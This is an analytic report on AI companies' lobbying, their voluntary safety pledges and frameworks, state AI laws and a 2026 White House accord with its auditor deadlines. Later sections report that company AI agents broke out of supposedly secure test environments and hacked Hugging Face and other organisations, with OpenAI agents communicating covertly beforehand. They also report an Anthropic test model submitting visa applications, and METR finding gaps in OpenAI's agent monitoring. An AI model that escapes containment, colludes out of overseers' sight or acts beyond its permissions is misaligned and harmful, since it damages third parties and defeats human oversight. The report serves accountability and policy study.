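Cunningham's word "advocacy" raises the question of whether papers in which companies recommend policies are lobbying. American law partly answers it. The U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, which sets out the terms of the Lobbying Disclosure Act, defines a lobbying contact as a communication on a client's behalf to a senior official, a member of Congress or their staff about matters such as a law or regulation. An article or report that a company publishes is not a lobbying contact, even if it recommends a law and senators read it. But research counts as lobbying activity if the company intends, when doing the work, to use it in lobbying contacts.

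Whether a company's research counts as lobbying depends on why it was written. A report that the company's economists write for its website is not lobbying, even if a lobbyist later finds it useful, but the same report is lobbying if they wrote it for the lobbyist to take to a meeting. Outsiders rarely know which purpose the economists had. The economists don't have to register as lobbyists unless they make more than one lobbying contact themselves and spend at least a fifth of their time working for the company on lobbying over three months.

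Official counts of lobbyists leave out much of a company's influence. The campaign group Public Citizen counted 6,110 people lobbying the federal government on AI in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022, according to Sludge (2026). Microsoft had 63 and Meta had 55. Of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were companies or their trade groups. Many of these buy AI or build data centres rather than develop models, so the figures overstate the developers' efforts.

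Policy papers can mix evidence and advocacy in ways that are hard for readers to separate. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) published proposals on preparing workers for AI, with an introduction by its chief economist. The document reports how people use AI and calls for more research. It also says that "access to AI should be a right", a principle that would suit a company selling that access. The proposal may still be a good one, but officials should give it the same scrutiny as a proposal from the company's lobbyists and look for an independent analysis of the same evidence.

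In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what officials treat as the problem, and ten mentioned influence over academics. Safety research can help set an agenda without recommending any policy. If most of the research that reaches officials concerns what a future model might do on its own, they may spend less time on how today's chatbots affect teenagers.

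### Signs a reader can use

Readers can't observe a company's motives directly, but they can often find out how a piece of research came about, including who chose the question. The AI Security Institute decided for itself how to test Mythos Preview, so Anthropic couldn't steer it towards the model's strengths. When a company chooses the question, it also matters whether a better product would solve the problem, as with factual errors, or whether the remedy might be to sell less.

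Who could have stopped publication also matters when judging a paper. Many papers list their authors' employers but not whether a company's lawyers or managers had to approve the text. Outside authors are more independent if their contract lets them publish whatever they find and lets the company remove only trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. A company's promise to publish its own staff's work is worth most if made before the results are in.

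Results that hurt the company deserve more trust than flattering ones, because a careless firm would harm itself by making a similar disclosure. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, test the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October 2026, described the gaps METR had found. Disclosing a flaw harms a company less if the flaw applies equally to every competitor, and may not harm it at all if the disclosure also promotes the model's abilities.

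A company's actions after an announcement can help show whether its concern about safety is sincere. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from most customers, which is better evidence of concern than the announcement, although a developer short of computing power would also have had reason to limit access. OpenAI was publishing safety research in 2024, but according to Fortune's sources it gave its staff only nine days to test GPT-4o before the launch.

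## Pledges to governments and company safety frameworks from 2023 to 2026

Starting in 2023, AI companies promised governments that they would take precautions against the dangers their research described. These commitments were voluntary but public, so outsiders could compare them with what the companies did. Researchers have scored 16 companies on their promises to the White House. Most of the leading developers also published safety frameworks, and two of these developers have since loosened some of their strictest promises.

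### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 President Biden announced that seven companies had made eight commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight that joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

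The scores in this table come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which turned each commitment into a set of yes-or-no questions.

| The companies promised to | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test their systems before release, partly with independent experts | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments, one another and outside researchers | 4 | 53% |
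| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Help outsiders find and report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Let users know when content is AI-generated, for example with watermarks | 4 | 92% |
| Publish their systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | 7 | 64% |
| Give priority to research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

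The July commitments covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then meant GPT-4 and its rivals. Taken literally, this let a company release a new model as capable as GPT-4 without testing it. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model; without this change, a smaller company that never overtook GPT-4 would have promised nothing.

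The commitments were also vague about what companies had to do. Companies promised to test their models but could decide how much testing was enough. They committed "generally" to protecting children, which could mean blocking abusive images, limiting children's use of chatbots or something else. Some commitments called for outside oversight, but as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported, they did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

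The White House presented the commitments as a first step while it prepared an executive order and planned to seek legislation. The companies said they would keep their promises until regulations covered the same issues. President Biden issued the order, which was meant to build on the commitments, in October 2023. The commitments remained in effect after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

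### How 16 companies scored

Wang and colleagues answered 30 questions about each of the 16 companies, using only what the company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers answered all 480 questions independently and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vague.

The commitment on testing shows how the scoring worked. It concerned red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and it became three questions. Did the company red-team its models itself? Did it bring in outsiders? Did the tests cover every risk named in the commitment, including weapons, hacking, bias and a model's ability to copy itself? Amazon got a point for its own staff's testing. It got none for outside testing, because the researchers found no evidence of any, and none for coverage, because they found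 no sign that it had tested for self-copying. Its score was therefore one out of three, or 33%. Across all the companies, seven got the point for internal testing, eight for external testing and two (Anthropic and OpenAI) for coverage. The average was

(7 + 8 + 2) ÷ (3 × 16) ≈ 35%

A company could score zero even if it had done some work. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point because it had not shown that they covered the right risks.

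Overall, the companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. It had signed only five months before the cut-off, but its iPhone business is unlikely to have prevented it from publishing more.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself could earn a company two of the 30 points, for sharing information, but that accounts for at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The seven companies that signed first also scored higher than the eight that followed in September (69% against 45%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' businesses already fitted the commitments better.

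Scores were lowest on protecting model weights. A thief who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, yet no company that builds frontier models got full marks for securing them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two points out of three. The researchers' headline average of 17% counts Palantir as zero. Their detailed table gives Palantir full marks because it is not known to build frontier models, which raises the average to 23%. Neither figure shows that security was poor, because companies may say little about their defences to avoid helping thieves, and some that scored zero mostly use other companies' models. But for each question, at least one developer gave a public answer, so the others could probably have said more.

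The 92% score for labelling AI-generated content is too high because the researchers gave full marks by default to the half of the companies that made no audio or image models. Anthropic got 4 of its 24 points this way. Without these automatic points, the average across all eight commitments falls from 53% to about 50%.

### What the scores leave out

The study scores companies on what they disclosed, but only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, so a secretive company could keep the other seven and still score badly. Companies could also score well despite poor work. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming despite its reportedly rushed testing of GPT-4o. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes child exploitation harder to detect.

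Wang and colleagues also could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave a federal institute access to their models, got the point for sharing information with the government. The commitments are more likely to have caused this, since it brought no obvious sales, but the companies might have had other reasons. Estimating the commitments' effect would require scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed, like the data King and Lenox had on chemical plants.

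The researchers recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they had done and what they had changed as a result. They praised Anthropic's web page matching its actions to its promises as a model for other companies. However, the researchers did not always accept companies' own assessments. Meta, for instance, claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing facts about its models, but the researchers gave it credit for this only under public reporting.

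The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, used broader criteria in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. It graded eight companies, and none got higher than a C+. Anthropic and OpenAI ranked highest, followed by Google DeepMind, while Meta and xAI got a D. The institute wants much stricter rules than any company follows, so its low grades partly reflect its own standards, but its ranking is similar to Wang and colleagues'.

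### The Seoul commitments

Governments sought more specific promises at a series of international summits. At the first, in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

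In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced commitments from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would decide at what point a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that threshold. If it could not do so, it committed "not to develop or deploy" the model. It would publish this in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

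This was a much stronger promise than any made to the White House, but it left each company to set its own thresholds. A company could also change its approach later if it gave its reasons publicly.

Three companies published frameworks before they signed: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind four days before the Seoul announcement. By the Paris deadline, ten of the original 16 signatories had published frameworks, although xAI's was only a draft, which it finalised in August 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled after September 2025, lists the same ten developers, plus Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were still missing from the list, months after the deadline.

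### How a safety framework works

Under a safety framework, a company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for that ability, and strengthens its safeguards if a model has it or might have it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has two thresholds. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

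Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic requires protections it calls ASL-3 for such models. Separate AI programs called classifiers check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Vetted users, such as biologists, can get exemptions. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways round the classifiers and takes extra precautions against theft of the model's weights.

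Anthropic first used these protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Its evaluators had found that the model might help novices make biological weapons, according to a *TIME* article described in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but that these tests did not prove the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

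In this case the framework seems to have worked. Anthropic says it pushed staff to develop better classifiers, and some other companies have since adopted similar ones. But Anthropic set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results, and it had an incentive to judge them leniently because crossing the threshold could mean paying for expensive safeguards or stopping work.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

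Anthropic revised its policy several times before making its largest change. In October 2024 it admitted some shortfalls in the policy's first year, including finishing one round of tests three days late. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before its models reached the level below. In May, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it decided that ASL-3 security need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that people trying to make bioweapons were more likely to trick the model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. This reasoning may be true, but the timing of the change was bound to make critics suspicious.

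Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of its former promises, including strong protection against theft by foreign governments, are now recommendations to the industry.

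Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each release a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

If one developer pauses, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8%. But if the other four then become less careful and each has a 2.5% chance, the total returns to about 9.6%, which cancels the benefit of the pause. Anthropic fears something like this, because a developer that falls behind would have less influence on its rivals and could do less research on the most advanced models. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

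The argument is coherent, but it depends on a guess about how rivals would respond, and the company making the guess profits from carrying on. All five developers in the example could use the same argument, and then none would pause. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a pause might also persuade others that the danger was real, because it would cost so much. They note that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending the release would not provoke the same reaction.

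Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but found that US policymakers had become more interested in competition and growth. A firm that restrained itself only to prevent a law would also have relaxed at this point, but so might a sincere firm that had been counting on a law to restrain its rivals.

Critics and defenders disagree about how binding the old promise was. Since October 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The first version had allowed this only in an extreme emergency. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise the policy. He conceded that people had easily got the impression that it was binding, and that Anthropic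 was responsible for this. A commenter on his post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was binding. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They pointed out that the existing protections remained in place, but they worried that other companies would use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

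Anthropic also made a less noticed change to its policy on AI that can do AI research. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to argue in detail that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, for a model that could make AI progress twice as fast, and no longer promised to provide the detailed argument. It had, however, published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that included some of what the argument would have covered.

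### What Anthropic promised instead

Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some models that it uses only internally. It has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a list of safety goals and reports whether it has met them. Chris Painter of METR read a draft of the policy and told *TIME* that Anthropic was going into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with its models (Slashdot, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

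The risk reports give outsiders more to examine, but Anthropic chooses what to remove from the public version. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a model past the new research threshold and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk. The company has tightened some of these rules since February, and in April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. In July it loosened the rule on which employees can read the full report. Previously all staff with regular security clearance could read it, but now the company only has to show it to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with some cuts. Anthropic said that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

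Anthropic also made promises that depend on its rivals:

- If it has a clear lead with a model past the research threshold, it will delay work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

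This is roughly what Askell and colleagues' model would predict. But Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether these promises apply. If outside auditors published their findings on every developer, Anthropic would find it harder to claim that it didn't know.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made some of its promises depend on rivals' actions ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Under its April 2025 framework, it would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any such change and still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The framework also allowed the release of a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards. Before 2025, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium risk", but it measured that risk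 after safeguards, so this second change is smaller than it sounds.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the new version as clearer than the old one and better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But the framework was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards worked and could always decide that it had reduced a risk "sufficiently".

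OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks its framework covers. It said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and that it would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced. OpenAI's earlier framework had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. If such a model is possible, a ban in the terms of service would do little to stop somebody determined to misuse it.

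In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. It also said that an upcoming system, Astra, may have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI began rewriting its framework again and tightened the restrictions on its research systems. It also paused the largest training run of its kind that it had planned, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A pause on this scale is expensive, so it is much better evidence of concern than a policy document, though it came after a model had broken into another company's systems.

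Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework and has mostly tightened it. The February 2025 version dealt with models that might deceive their developers, and the September version described in more detail how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds, so that it assesses and reduces some risks before they reach the most serious level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also describes a higher security standard for models that criminals might misuse, with added protection against insiders and well-funded groups. This standard is still well below the protection against foreign governments that Anthropic now recommends to the industry. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

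### How laws took up the frameworks

By 2026 the law required large developers to do some of what they had earlier volunteered to do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. It covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits, which will be annual from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

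Developers can use the European Union's code of practice to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way. Signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and in many cases must have independent experts evaluate their models. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under New York's law, the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue.

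Companies can reasonably take some credit for what these laws contain. Anthropic had hoped that its framework would influence legislation, and Williams and Freund agree that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe.

California's law also makes a company's promises enforceable, because a developer must follow the framework it publishes and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. This turns self-regulation into co-regulation, but it gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can revise its framework if it publishes its reasons, so Anthropic could probably have dropped its promise to pause without breaking the law.

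Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the documents they write for regulators. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May and said that its Preparedness Framework included practices beyond what the law required. Separating the two kinds of document is sensible if it lets a company experiment without risking a fine, but customers may then be relying on promises that no regulator will enforce.

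Courts might enforce some of those promises indirectly. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that courts in the United States can already use voluntary standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires when deciding whether a company was negligent. The paper cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court found the owner at fault even though most tugs had no receiver either, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse weak safeguards merely by showing that its rivals' were no better.

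## The White House commitment of 2026 and the planned industry standards body

California, New York and Illinois had turned some of the companies' promises into law by 2026, but the federal government had not. Two projects that year tried to fill the gap without legislation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI planned a standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers, and six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump. In December the six accepted deadlines for carrying out the accord, but they face no penalty for missing them.

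| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2026 | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an AI standards body |
| July | AI agents that OpenAI is testing break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 23 September | Sam Altman tells the UN Security Council that OpenAI will slow down |
| 24 September | The Information reports plans for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the accord |
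| 15 October | The White House's AI task force holds its first official meeting |
| 3 December | The task force and the companies agree deadlines |
| 31 December | Deadline for hiring outside auditors |
| 31 January 2027 | Deadline for minimum standards on internal controls |

### Hassabis's proposal and the Hugging Face attack

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued in an essay that artificial general intelligence was "probably only a few short years away" and that the world was not ready for it. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that Hassabis wanted the United States to create a standards body funded by AI developers. The body would examine the most advanced models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous.

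A body that examined each model before release would go further than FINRA, which mostly polices how brokers treat their customers and does not approve every investment they sell. It would be closer to the agencies that approve new medicines. The coordinated slowdown would remove the fear of falling behind that discourages a developer from pausing alone. But competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, so the slowdown would probably need government backing.

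The attack on Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models, happened the same month. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from internal environments that should have been secure, and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another beforehand. Members of Congress demanded urgent action. According to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), Google later admitted to an incident too, and the victims of the three companies' systems included government agencies. Because three leading developers were involved, none of them could easily dismiss the attacks as a problem with a competitor's systems.

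Developers began to talk openly about slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the most outspoken, and OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September. Twenty-one countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for international oversight of the most advanced models. AFP reports that they asked for mandatory testing and independent reviews, and that the United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not sign.

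### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were working on their own standards body. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) summarises what The Information, a technology news site, learned from people familiar with the plan. The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had considered several well-known people for chief executive. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

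The three companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. This preference counts in their favour, because a firm that only wanted to escape supervision would probably not have asked for it. But they also had selfish reasons to ask, since federal backing could have forced rivals to follow the same rules and protected the three from antitrust lawsuits.

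Without federal backing, the authority would lack most of what makes FINRA effective.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its power | An Act of Congress | An agreement among companies |
| Government supervision | The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions, bans and expulsion | Not set out |
| What happens to a firm outside it | It cannot trade with the public | It can go on releasing models |
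| Funding | Fees from member firms | Presumably the companies |

Customers could provide some of the missing enforcement. If banks and hospitals bought only from developers with a certified audit, a developer that left the authority would lose sales, much as chemical distributors lost business if they failed audits that manufacturers relied on. But customers have little influence over models that a company uses only internally, and the model that attacked Hugging Face was not on sale. The authority's standards would have to cover both how well a model performs in tests and how the company contains it during testing.

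The standards body's most useful job may be certifying auditors. If developers can choose their own auditors, auditors have reason to compete by being lenient, and a common certificate could set a minimum standard for all of them. But it could also weaken audits, because developers who control the certificate could withhold it from an auditor who asked awkward questions.

Smaller developers have grounds to fear rules written by three of the largest. While membership is voluntary, they can ignore the rules, but the authority then does not constrain developers that stay out. If Congress later made membership compulsory, the rules would bind everyone, and a test designed around the founders' products and budgets could keep competitors out. Having outsiders on the board and requiring government approval of each rule would reduce that danger. FINRA has both safeguards, and the NASD's behaviour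 in the 1990s, when dealers dominated its committees, shows why it needs them.

A private authority would avoid the constitutional objection that brokers have raised against FINRA, but only because it would have none of the government's power to punish and would therefore be weaker.

### What the six companies signed

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was meanwhile promoting a simpler arrangement. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who traces the idea to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, in the week before the accord. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft. Huang helped gather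 support, and he and administration officials helped shape the text.

The dinner took place the same week news of the Standards Authority came out. An accord without a new organisation may have appealed to companies that disliked the authority, but the timing alone doesn't show that Zuckerberg meant to undercut it.

Trump and the executives agreed the accord over lunch at the White House on 29 September. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the people who signed besides Trump:

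- Dario Amodei for Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai for Google
- Mark Zuckerberg for Meta
- Greg Brockman for OpenAI
- Jensen Huang for Nvidia
- Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Press reports call the document both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, with fewer than 400 words, and sets out four layers of control.

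| Layer | The promise in September | The deadline agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December and have minimum standards in place by 31 January |
| Internal oversight | Give staff enough authority to make the controls work | Form a team by 31 December |
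| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire one by 31 December |
| Board committee | Have directors evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January |

Five of the six companies (all but xAI) had already promised the White House in 2023 to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. But an auditor who examines a company's controls can learn things that someone testing a single model can't, such as whether staff can stop a dangerous experiment. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. An auditor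 who interviewed those staff might have discovered this before the attack.

The board committee is the accord's main addition to the 2023 promises. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, INPO took its complaints mostly to the executives responsible for the problem, and little changed for two years. A committee of directors that receives the auditor's report directly would make such a delay less likely. Its power depends on who can replace the directors. Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so a committee there would find it hard to restrain him for long.

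The accord's reported terms don't require a company to publish its auditor's findings. A careless company can therefore announce an audit just as a careful one can, and it risks difficult questions from its directors but not the lost sales and lawsuits that would follow a bad public report. Publishing even a short verdict would make the audit much more informative, and a company could still keep security details private.

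AFP reports that the companies agreed to hold regular meetings, but no reported term lets Google's engineers inspect Anthropic's controls or gives Meta the findings of OpenAI's auditor. A company will therefore learn little from the accord about whether its rivals are cutting corners. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", but that better describes INPO, where engineers from one utility inspect another's plant.

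### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that Johnson had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fell short. The text contains no penalties, so a company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. They can pursue a company or a hacker who commits a crime, but failing to hire an auditor is not a crime.

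Embarrassment can still be a useful penalty if outsiders can see the breach. Journalists will be able to ask on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor, and a company that cannot name one will look bad. They will find it much harder to learn whether the controls work or whether a committee of directors ignored a warning. The accord's moral force is therefore strongest for commitments that a company can meet by filling a post or holding a meeting.

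Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked in comments to AFP who would punish companies that failed to comply, and pointed out that an audit won't stop incidents like those of the summer. But he also thought companies could not simply ignore a voluntary code while calls for regulation were growing. A court might use the accord as evidence of what a reasonably careful developer does, as courts have done with voluntary standards in other industries. A company that falsely told customers it was complying could also face a claim for deceiving them.

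The accord's last paragraph says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and said it was not meant to be the only thing the industry would ever do.

### The task force and its deadlines

After the lunch, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to oversee AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who knows the FINRA model well because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump chose to lead the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, is one of the vice chairs.

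The task force's first action was firmer than the accord. It told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately, after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. Outsiders can't tell how well the directive works unless the government discloses the incidents reported to it.

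The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on risks, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

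The December deadlines came out of a meeting between the task force and the six signatories. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for its controls, so the auditor may at first have nothing definite to check them against. The directors may also meet before the auditor has found anything. Unless the Standards Authority opens before the end of the year, companies will have to choose their auditors without its certificate.

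The companies also set the standards themselves. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that signatories had committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". One company could bar a model from the open internet during a dangerous test while another allowed access with a supervisor watching, and both would have met the deadline.

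The deadlines improve on the September accord, which had none. They also give the government an occasion to ask what each company has done, and a company that has promised officials a date will find it harder to delay.

### The pressures behind the pledges

The public was worried about AI before the companies signed, and Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a later poll in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown. New data centres also faced opposition in both parties, and Trump said the executives at the lunch had agreed to win local people over by giving more money to schools or reducing energy costs. Congressional elections were five weeks away, so Trump also had reason to want a visible response.

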